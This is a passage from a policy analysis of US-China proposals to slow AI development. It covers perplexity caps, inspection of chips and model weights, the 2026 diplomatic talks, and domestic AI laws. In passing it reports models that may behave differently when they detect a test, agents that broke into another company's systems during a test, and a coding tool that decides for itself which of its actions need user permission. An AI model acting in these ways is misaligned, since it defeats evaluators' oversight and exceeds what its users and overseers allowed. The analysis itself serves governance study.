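Ivanov tried to estimate the size of this gap by comparing models released between January 2025 and July 2026. When perplexity stayed the same, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore about 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the result also holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies under a cap would presumably put more effort into post-training, which could make the slowdown smaller.

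In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project say they think existing base models may already be good enough to defeat a limit on pre-training perplexity. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of these models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter systems without breaking the limit. In that case, developers could get around the limit with a model everyone knew about, without hiding anything.

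They also worry about companies gaming the measure. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, although the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it harder to judge an unusual tokenizer or a new training method, which a company could have adopted for good reasons. Manheim agrees that a company could deliberately spoil its score, but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives.

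The cap could also create what Larsen and colleagues call overhang. Companies would keep discovering better training methods but could not use them in larger steps. If the cap ended, or a company broke it, the unused discoveries could produce a sudden jump, and rivals might steal them in the meantime. The researchers would therefore prefer to limit pretraining research as well. They still support the perplexity cap as a start, because a delay is useful and companies could improve the standard later. They would want a reasonable third party to adjudicate.

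### Who would keep the lead?

A limit that covers only new models may preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose one company has a base model at 0.76 and its rival has one at 0.82, measured on the same scale. If both stop training base models, the leader still has the better one and can keep selling it and improving it through post-training. The follower has much the same complaint as Pakistan, which objects to a ban on producing bomb material because it would leave India with a larger stock.

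The advantage could be worth a great deal. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, a column on a proposed pause by the United States and China, argues that current models could support years of innovation and economic growth even if frontier development stopped. If so, the leader has less reason to refuse a freeze and the follower has more.

A common ceiling would help the follower more. If no base model could go below 0.70, the company at 0.82 would be free to catch up, while the leader would have to stop. The leader might still have more chips and better post-training. A percentage limit on research computing, by contrast, would preserve the existing ratio. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing as Chinese ones. If both sides used 15% for research, the American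 companies would still have about 16 times as much research computing.

The ChinaTalk article is mainly about what would happen if the United States slowed down alone. Its author starts from estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind and that the gap would be roughly twice as long if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones. He concludes that limits on American research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases might not shrink it at all, because Chinese companies would also have to wait longer for new models to learn from. This is an argument for American restraint, but a Chinese negotiator could use the same figures to argue against a joint freeze.

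The seven-month figure comes from comparing public release dates, which don't show what companies have built but not released. The author adds about two months to the American lead because American companies often keep their best models internal for months. The two months are his own estimate, and a government deciding whether to accept a freeze would want better evidence of how far behind it would be.

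## How could existing AI systems be inspected, and what would it show?

Suppose a company declares 100,000 AI chips, twelve trained models and a set of test results, and inspectors from a rival country come to check. They could check the chips in days, using methods familiar to arms inspectors. Confirming what the models are requires more access, and some of the methods still need years of research. Nobody knows how to prove that the company has no other copy of a model, or that a model could never do more than it did in the tests.

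Shih and colleagues divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they consider complementary. An inspection could use all three. People can visit sites, read records and question staff. Cryptography can prove that a file is the same one the developer declared earlier. Devices in or beside the chips can record what the chips are doing.

### Chips and data centres

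The inspection starts with each government's list of its data centres, their owners, and the types and serial numbers of the AI chips in each. Inspectors can check the list against sales records, since only a few companies design advanced AI chips. If the records show 1.2 million chips delivered to a country and its government declares one million, the government has to account for the other 200,000. Some may have failed, and owners may have sold others abroad.

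Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ways to check where an exported chip is, who is using it and whether that use is prohibited. American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks, which would take about a year to introduce. They focus mainly on export controls but think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. Smuggled chips are harder to trace, and for chips made in China, the United States would depend largely on Chinese records. A count of the chips in one country also leaves out any that its companies rent abroad.

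Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction. According to Scher and Thiergart, the pictures are unlikely to show whether the computers inside use AI chips, and analysts may struggle to tell a data centre from another industrial building. Electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips a site has. At about one megawatt for every 1,000 H100s, a site with 50,000 should draw around 50 megawatts, and a reading of 80 megawatts would need an explanation.

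Secretly breaking a training cap of 10^27 FLOP would take roughly 100,000 chips, which would draw about 100 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis suggesting that outsiders could detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s. It acknowledges that the analysis doesn't establish the smallest facility outsiders could find, and that researchers haven't studied deliberate concealment closely enough. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious and think a search may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

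On either figure, 100,000 chips in one building would be hard to hide, but a government could spread them over 20 sites of 5,000 each. Developers are getting better at distributed training, which splits one job among distant data centres, so the 20 sites might still train a single model.

Inspectors can check a declared site by looking at a random sample of its chips. Suppose the site declares 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random, the chance that all 300 chips are there is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of noticing that chips are missing. They would want to visit several sites at once or leave cameras behind, so that the owner couldn't move the same chips from one site to the next. Baker and colleagues also suggest borrowing a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a nuclear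 plant with its plans to check for hidden rooms.

None of this requires new technology, but it would be a much bigger job than the INF baseline. That is because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, though probably only a small fraction contain AI chips.

### Models and their training records

A developer would list every trained model above an agreed size, including unreleased ones. For each model, it would give the date training finished, the amount of computing used, the location of every copy of the weights, and a cryptographic hash of the weights. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody can recover the weights from the string. The developer could therefore give a rival government the hashes of all its models without revealing the weights.

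If inspectors later find a model, they can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the list. A match shows that the weights are the same, but a mismatch does not rule out an altered copy of a listed model, because slightly changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint while the model behaves just as before. To recognise an altered copy, inspectors would need a reliable record of every change. Scher and Thiergart describe tamper-resistant audit trails that could show whether one model is a slightly modified version of another.

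Computing a fingerprint is routine, but it is harder to prove that the company's chips are running the model an inspector checked, because the company controls the machines. One solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this would take one to four years to develop. They doubted that existing chips could resist a government that had them in its own buildings and wanted to extract the key.

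Inspectors would also want to know whether the list of models is complete. They can compare the training that a company declares with what its chips could have done, much as inspectors compared South Africa's declared uranium with what its plant could have produced. A company with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, could perform at most about 3.2 × 10^27 operations in a year. In practice chips run well below their peak:

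| Average use of the chips | Operations in a year |
|---|---|
| 35% of peak | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 40% of peak | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 45% of peak | 1.4 × 10^27 |

If inspectors can't tell whether the true rate was 35% or 45%, they are unsure about roughly 3 × 10^26 operations. That is about 15 times what Epoch AI estimates it took to train GPT-4, so a company could hide a substantial model within that uncertainty. Honest records may also understate the operations used, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations that actually used 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest company could claim that secret training was this kind of repetition.

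Inspectors can also test whether a declared training run took place. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training. An inspector picks two successive copies at random, starts from the earlier one, repeats the declared steps with the same data and code, and checks that the result is close to the later one. Repeating 1% of a 10^27 FLOP run would take 10,000 chips about a month, in a data centre that both governments trusted. Scher and Thiergart expected this method to take one to five years to develop. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fabricate records that pass, so inspectors would need further tests to catch forgeries.

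For a model that already exists, the method works only if the developer kept the intermediate copies, the data and the settings, because new equipment can't fill gaps in old records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, which would give verifiers raw evidence of how the chips were used. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Both ideas would help much more with models trained after the equipment is in place than with one that finished training in 2025.

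Employees may know about models that a company left off its list. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A company would find it hard to train a frontier model without many people knowing, so inspectors could interview engineers, and governments could protect those who report violations. How well interviews and reports work depends on how many people know about a hidden model and how loyal they are to the company. Both would become less reliable if AI systems took over more of the engineering.

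### Capabilities and safeguards

What evaluators can learn about a model depends a great deal on their access.

| Access | What evaluators can do | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public version | Test what ordinary users can get | Unreleased models, and abilities that safeguards conceal |
| Queries without the usual safeguards | Test the model's underlying abilities | Abilities that need further training to bring out |
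| The weights | Examine the model's internal workings and train it further | Techniques that nobody has discovered yet |
| Logs and staff | Learn how the company uses the model and what its own tests found | Whatever the company left out of the logs or staff won't discuss |

Querying the public version of a model is the easiest kind of inspection to arrange, but the least informative. Baker and colleagues point out that it reveals nothing about models that a company or government uses only internally, perhaps for cyberattacks or AI research. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers, for instance by their internet addresses, and answer them with a different model. Embedded evaluators should be harder to fool this way because they have access similar to an employee's.

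Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because another tester might have succeeded with better instructions, more computing time or some additional training. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Scher and Thiergart think that securing an evaluation is mostly a set of narrow technical problems, but that making it informative will take long-term scientific work. They say it may be impossible to prove that testers have found everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

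The parties to a cap on capability need to know the most a model can do. A perplexity cap is easier to check, because inspectors with access to the base model can measure its perplexity on a text the developer has never seen and get a definite number for those weights and that text. But a base model's score doesn't reflect anything the developer adds later.

A model's measured abilities can therefore rise after the inspectors leave. The developer might connect the model to better tools or give it more time on each problem without changing the weights, or might train it further. Ivanov's comparison of open models suggests that such gains can be large even when perplexity stays the same.

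Some safeguards are in the service built around a model. A company may filter what users ask and what the model answers, and watch its accounts for abuse. Inspectors can try to get past the filters and read the logs, which would give them a fair idea of how the service was working that week. But someone who has copied the weights can run the model without the filters. Scher and Thiergart also note that developers often modify a model after outside testers see it and before customers get it, so inspectors would need to know what had changed.

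Governments may not be able to do much of this testing themselves. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that it is unclear whether any US government agency would have enough computing power to run its own tests. Relying on developers' own results would be cheaper, but the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

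### Readiness and cost

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design each method and put it into use:

| Method | Technical feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
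| Detailed records of training runs | High | Under 1 year |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer signals | High | 2–4 years |
| Proving that two models are the same | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Re-running parts of training | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring devices beside chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. They assume political support like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and have low confidence in most of these estimates. They count the years from when governments start working seriously. Shih and colleagues, writing two years after Scher and Thiergart, still described the available methods as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

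*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, similarly finds that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment. It also finds that, with serious effort, verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

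- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three could start soonest. A determined government could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make much more progress. This assessment comes from a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed.

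The layers inside the chips could be extremely expensive if existing chips turn out to be insecure. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Attaching sensors to the chips already in use would be cheaper, but precise measurements might require one sensor per chip, or millions in total. Research funding has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues cite $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and between $2 million and $10 million expected for related hardware after an announcement in 2025.

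### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Like missiles, AI chips come from a few factories, are separate objects, and are hard to hide in large numbers. Inspectors can check whether a list of chips is correct and, with less certainty, whether it is complete.

Inspectors can't draw up a balance for model weights the way they did for South Africa's uranium, because copying weights leaves the original intact. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could watch a company erase a drive and still not know whether there was another copy in a different building or country.

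An inspector's report on a model's abilities might be out of date within months, whereas a missile keeps roughly the same range unless someone rebuilds it.

Inspectors could therefore support some claims much better than others:

| Claim | How well an inspection could support it |
|---|---|
| A listed site holds about as many chips as declared | Very well |
| There is no hidden site with 100,000 chips | Fairly well, if sales records, power data and intelligence agree |
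| There are no hidden chips anywhere | Not with confidence |
| A file contains the model the developer declared | Very well, with direct access to the weights |
| The developer has no undeclared frontier model | Weakly, and mostly through staff and records |
| Nobody has another copy of the weights | Not with confidence |
| A model can do a particular task | Very well |
| Nobody could get the model to do that task | Not with confidence |

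Undeclared copies are less useful without chips to run them. If inspectors have ruled out a large hidden stock of chips, a government with an undeclared copy can't secretly run hundreds of thousands of instances of it, though it could still run a few. Baker and colleagues limit their framework to uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months, partly because smaller uses could fall within the margin of error. They acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even on a small scale.

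Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a heavily guarded, closely monitored data centre. This could work well for a model that developers train there from the start. For an older model, inspectors would have to take the company's word that no one had taken a copy out before the monitoring began.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Companies and governments would object less to telling inspectors where their data centres are than to showing them the weights. A list of sites could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Weights and training code are more sensitive because a rival that obtained them could use them immediately. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures governments might guard this information as closely as the location of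 their nuclear weapons.

Most proposals try to let inspectors check a claim without seeing the data behind it. The engineering blog amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, calls this "structured transparency". The two sides agree on a short list of claims that outsiders may check, and the developer withholds the weights, the training data and anything else the checks don't require.

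Existing AI systems could be inspected in a secure room. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers so that it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the room around them, and can block radio signals, search people on their way out and limit how much information leaves. The developer brings in its model and the inspectors run their tests, each of which might report only a "yes" or "no".

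A yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information, so 10,000 answers come to 1,250 bytes. The weights of a trillion-weight model take up two trillion bytes, so inspectors couldn't extract them this way. A few well-chosen questions could still reveal a valuable secret, such as whether the company uses a particular training method. The developer will therefore want to see the tests in advance, but it can then prepare the model to pass them.

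Short answers also make it hard to follow up on unexpected results. A human inspector who sees one will want to look at the details and design another test. Baker and colleagues discuss physically isolating inspectors who volunteer for this work, or using AI systems as auditors and wiping their memory afterwards. An AI auditor would have to be reliable enough for both governments to trust it, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear when that will be possible.

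Chips with built-in protection could replace the secure room. Some already offer "confidential computing", which is meant to let two parties combine encrypted data in a program both have approved, without either seeing the other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. The participants were cooperating, but a hostile government would work hard to break the protection, and chip security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who, in 2020, used a laptop to break an Intel security module with a high security certification.

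Equipment that inspectors install could contain hidden features for spying or sabotage. The proposed remedy is to use simple devices with published designs, let both sides examine them, and take a random sample apart. It would be harder to keep a company's defences against theft secret, because inspectors would need information that could also help a spy steal the model's weights. To judge whether a copy of the weights could have left the building, they would have to find out who can reach the files, how the network connects to the outside, and where the security is weak.

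## What have governments demanded and accepted?

Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have asked to inspect the other's AI models or chips before discussing limits. The closest to a precondition was an August 2026 post by a Chinese social media account asking for proof that American safety rules apply to American companies. The two governments went on to set up a dialogue and reach a loose understanding about military decisions without anyone inspecting either side's systems. Some domestic laws let officials examine existing models but don't stop developers from training new ones.

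### The condition of 30 August

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. Their governments had last held such talks in May 2024, as Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. An existing system, Anthropic's cybersecurity model Mythos, seems to have helped bring them back. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Mythos frightened American officials into opening a dialogue. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Perfil, Chinese officials were increasingly worried that someone would use Mythos against their country, and questioned why Anthropic refused China access even for ordinary uses.

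On 30 August, with the talks still unscheduled, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, published a long attack on Anthropic on WeChat, titled *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease"). Much of the post is about Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which China's industry ministry had recently accused of sending users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. Yuyuan Tantian also complained that Claude Code now decided by default which of its own actions needed a user's permission.

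They then set out two principles for the coming talks. First, the two countries should together separate real security threats from mere technological competition. The countries could then jointly test and limit abilities that could cause severe harm, while ordinary research and business should be free from secret interference. Second, a country that wants to discuss rules must show that the rules bind its own companies. They wrote that the two countries might enter substantive discussions only after the United States had done so.

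Bloomberg's English report, *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), summarised this as a demand for proof that American AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The Chinese text is a little looser and raises disclosure and auditing in a rhetorical question: before asking China to restrict models and disclose risks, shouldn't the United States investigate its own companies, have them explain publicly how and why they identify users, and have them accept a third-party audit?

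Yuyuan Tantian did not ask for Chinese inspectors, so an American firm could carry out the audit. The audit would mainly cover how a product handles its users' data, and might never examine Anthropic's weights or unreleased models. Even if the United States had done everything the post asked, China might still have learned almost nothing about existing American models and chips.

The post was also a signal rather than a formal government demand. Bloomberg describes the account as one that often signals official policy thinking, which lets the government test a position without committing to it. China's official position was much less definite. A day after the post, Xiao wrote that Beijing had not yet publicly stated a clear agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue, and that the United States was therefore shaping most of the agenda.

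Yuyuan Tantian cited an executive order on AI from earlier in the year as evidence that Washington was being lenient with American companies. It said an early draft would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before release, and that the final version cut this to 30 days and made participation voluntary. The complaint has some basis, since no federal law requires American developers to report dangerous capabilities. But Yuyuan Tantian ignored the states, some of which do regulate developers.

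### From Washington to Shenzhen

The talks went ahead three weeks later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials led by Vice Premier He Lifeng on the weekend before Xi's state visit to the United States, and afterwards called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Bessent had focused on creating a channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents.

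Trump and Xi approved the channel that week and agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. A country could therefore withhold information about an incident without clearly violating the agreement.

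The governments even described the agreement in different words. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, according to Yangcheng Pai's Chinese-language report *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on AI* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still used "artificial intelligence". The difference in name hardly matters, but a similar disagreement over a word like "frontier" or "audit" would matter a great deal.

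On 10 November, Bessent told a dinner in New York that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices at their next meeting. These would cover evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called at the same dinner for cooperation and careful handling of differences, according to Phoenix's *Bessent: US to focus on "super intelligence" talks with China at APEC* (2026). That Chinese-language report doesn't mention the August condition.

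Specialists also compared methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, but that experiment concerned a limit in a treaty the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in 1974, and each country measured one of the other's nuclear explosions. The exchange Bessent described isn't tied to any agreed limit and needn't involve testing any model. American and Chinese officials could explain to each other how they look for hacking abilities without either side learning what the other's best unreleased model can do. Bessent also spoke only of testing models before release, which would leave out those already on the market.

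Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC they had agreed that at least some minimal limits would be good. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to HK01's *Trump: discussed AI with President Xi* (2026, in Chinese).

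Over the next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety regulation but ruled out anything that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. UDN's *Third Trump–Xi meeting* (in Chinese) reported that the two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relations. None of these accounts describes a limit on training, a declaration of what either country holds, or a way of checking anything. Officials expected the two presidents to meet a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

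### Was the condition met?

Between August and November, the United States did not do what Yuyuan Tantian had asked. Congress passed no law requiring AI companies to accept audits. Several companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord at the end of September, but the accord is voluntary and came after Trump and Xi had set up their dialogue.

China's government didn't formally withdraw the condition either, because it had never formally imposed it. The published Chinese accounts of the two summits don't mention it. One could argue that the condition still stands, since the post concerned only "substantive" discussions. A dialogue, an incident channel and an exchange of testing practices might not count as substantive, and the talks have not reached the joint testing and limits that the writers had in mind. If American officials propose a cap on training compute, Chinese negotiators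 could bring the condition back.

In practice, though, both governments ignored this condition. Xi discussed limits with Trump without the proof that was supposed to come first. This suggests that the condition was a bargaining position or a way of answering American criticism before a summit, and that Chinese leaders did not see it as a reason to stay away. The episode is weak evidence about what would happen if one government formally demanded to inspect the other's models, because that would be a much larger demand and harder to drop quietly.

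### Human control without inspectors

The United States and China have twice agreed that people should stay in charge of military AI. In one of these agreements, reached in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting, but neither described a way to verify it.

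The understanding reached in Shenzhen in 2026 is broader and less firm. Bessent revealed it in a television interview on 20 November, and VOA found that no written statement issued after the talks included it. According to Frudd, Bessent described it in two ways, saying that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version might let a drone choose its own target in an attack that wasn't major, which the first would rule out. Xi's published remark about keeping AI under human control doesn't mention the military.

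Neither understanding depends on knowing which models or chips the other country has, and the same is true of other bans on particular uses. Even an inspector who found an officer at the controls might not learn how much the officer relied on the computer. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A country could then keep a person in every decision but lose most of the benefit of doing so.

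The Chinese and American militaries also have reasons to test the limits of the 2026 understanding. According to Liao, China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Frudd reports that in September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills that would protect human judgment in American military decisions had not passed.

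These understandings were easy to reach partly because neither government had to reveal a secret, give up a weapon or admit a foreign official. They may still be useful, because once a government has publicly promised to keep humans in control, its own officers and engineers can cite that promise to oppose removing that control. But a rival planning for war would be unwise to rely on these promises.

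### Why each side distrusts the other

American officials doubt that Chinese companies and the Chinese government would keep to an agreement. Much of this distrust concerns distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. According to UDN's *CCTV's "Yuyuan Tantian" hits back*, in Chinese, Anthropic has accused seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of using large numbers of fake accounts to distil Claude. It has also alleged that Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. China's foreign ministry called Anthropic's report a smear.

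If the accusations are true, Chinese companies have secretly broken a foreign supplier's rules on a large scale, and an American negotiator could reasonably ask whether they would treat a cap on training any differently. But the evidence comes largely from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and wants tighter restrictions on them. Breaking a company's terms of service is also much less serious than breaking a promise between governments.

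Bessent made a broader charge in November, saying that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier. He was plainly exaggerating. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Xiao points out that a Chinese model reportedly helped to contain the agents. But anyone can download many of the best Chinese models and remove their safeguards, and Chinese officials could not recall those copies.

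Chinese officials and state media suspect that Americans talk about safety to hold China back. The state-owned newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September plan for slowing AI a "cold war script", according to HK01's *Anthropic calls for slower AI development* (in Chinese). Amodei wants to slow frontier work, but he also wants the United States to stop selling China advanced chips and chip-making equipment, prevent distillation and protect model weights from theft. The newspaper interprets the plan as a way for the United States to widen its lead first and then offer China a joint slowdown on American terms.

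Several statements and actions by American officials support this suspicion. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said the day after the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. At about the same time, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive circles, according to Yicai's Chinese-language report *Foreign Ministry: all parties should work together on AI* (2026).

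The charge that America is trying to contain China is also useful to Chinese officials, who can use it to dismiss almost any request for information. Some measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, would be sensible even if the two countries were friends. Nor has Washington blocked all chip sales, since it has licensed some sales of NVIDIA's H200 chips to China. Yet a Chinese official who handed over a list of data centres would be giving it to a government that is openly trying to limit how many chips those data centres contain. One side's verification therefore looks like intelligence gathering to the other, as it did in the 1961 argument over inspection between McCloy and Zorin.

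Each government has meanwhile been examining the other's products without the other's agreement, since anyone can study a product that is on sale or free to download. Xiao recounts that American officials considered extra security reviews for Chinese models and open-weight systems, while China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Claude, after which Alibaba stopped its staff from using it. Such reviews don't reveal what a company has kept to itself, and in this case each government's review gave the other a new grievance.

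Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington issued its chip rules anyway, and Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen and talked about AI. So the distrust has not prevented talks, at least while neither government was asking the other to open a data centre to inspection. Xiao's proposals are similarly modest, starting with emergency contacts in each government and a technical group that meets regularly to compare ways of testing models and reporting incidents.

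### Does domestic law reach models already built?

A government has much more power over companies in its own market than over a rival state. Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market to document it and publish a summary of its training data. For models already on the market before that date, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

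The act sets stricter duties for models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, which it presumes to pose a "systemic risk". Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that much. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The history of an old model can be hard to reconstruct, as the history of South Africa's uranium was for inspectors. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission accepted that developers might find some information about older models' training data impossible or disproportionately hard to recover. Developers may leave out this information if they say so and explain why, and they don't have to retrain the model.

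The Commission can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the company's documents don't settle whether it is complying or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through the company's programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for the source code. Since August 2026, if a company refuses, the Commission has been able to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This arrangement comes close to the baseline inspections in arms treaties, because the company makes a declaration first, the Commission then has a right of access, and refusal carries a penalty.

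A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed parts of the act in 2026, mainly by postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The Commission's original proposal for the package kept the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models and the power to evaluate them.

Most of the act's duties, however, begin only when a company puts a model on the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research falls largely outside the act. The act also does not cap how much computation a company can use to train a model. A company that expects a planned model to cross the 10^25 threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can then train the model.

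California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, goes a little further into companies' internal work. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on each new or substantially changed frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. California can therefore learn something about an unreleased model, although the company writes the summary and no state inspector tests the model.

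Illinois will also require companies to undergo audits from 2028. How much the auditors learn about existing models will depend on whether they test the models or only read the companies' records.

In China, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This applies to old and new models alike. Under a technical standard from 2024, the company puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The standard deals mostly with forbidden content, discrimination and similar problems, so a model could pass without anyone measuring its hacking ability. The rules don't apply to a model that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China.

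Newer Chinese rules regulate products even more closely. Since 15 July 2026, companies offering chatbots that imitate people have faced requirements about telling users that they are talking to an AI, preventing excessive dependence and protecting minors. A commentary published by cnyes describes this as a shift from reviewing content to regulating how companies design their products. The rules may help users, but Chinese officials, let alone American ones, wouldn't learn from them how capable the best Chinese models are.

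| Measure | Existing models it reaches | Who examines them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the European market, with older ones due to comply by August 2027 | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses |
| California's frontier law | Frontier models, including some in internal use | The developer, which reports to the state |
| Illinois's audit duty | Depends on the scope of the audits, from 2028 | Auditors |
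| China's assessments and filings | Models behind services offered to the public in China | The provider, with review by regulators |

None of these measures restricts what a company may train. The European and Californian laws make companies assess and disclose risks, and the Chinese rules control which services reach the public. A company that fails to meet these requirements may lose customers or pay a fine, which gives it a reason to train more carefully, but it can keep building larger models.

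The American government took the most drastic action against existing models on 12 June 2026, without relying on any of these systems. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic said it would disable both models for all users, and that the government had not given it details of the national security concern, according to a Reuters report quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026).

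The suspension was temporary. As an export control, it restricted who could use the two models but did not require Anthropic to delete the weights or stop training their successors. It does show that the US government can take an existing American model out of use very quickly, without first publishing an evaluation. A Chinese official could read it as proof that American companies are subject to strict rules, or that those rules are meant to keep foreigners out.

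## How have AI developers responded?

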